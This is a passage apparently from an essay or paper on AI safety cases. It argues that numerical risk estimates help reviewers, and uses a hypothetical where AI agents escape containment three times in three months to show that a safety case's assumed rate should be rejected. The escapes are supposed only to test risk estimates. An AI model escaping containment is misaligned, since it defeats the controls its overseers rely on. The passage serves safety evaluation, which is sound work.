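The objection is a convincing reason not to use such a figure as proof that a threshold has been met, but it is weaker against the calculation itself, which reviewers can use to see that a 1% doubt outweighs everything else in the case. Experts can also give ranges, and other people can check their estimates for the more common steps. Suppose a safety case assumes that agents will escape containment once a year, but three escapes occur in the first three months. If the assumption were correct and escapes were independent, this would happen only about 0.2% of the time. The company would have good reason to reject the estimate and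 any figure for catastrophe that depends on it, long before a catastrophe could test that figure directly.
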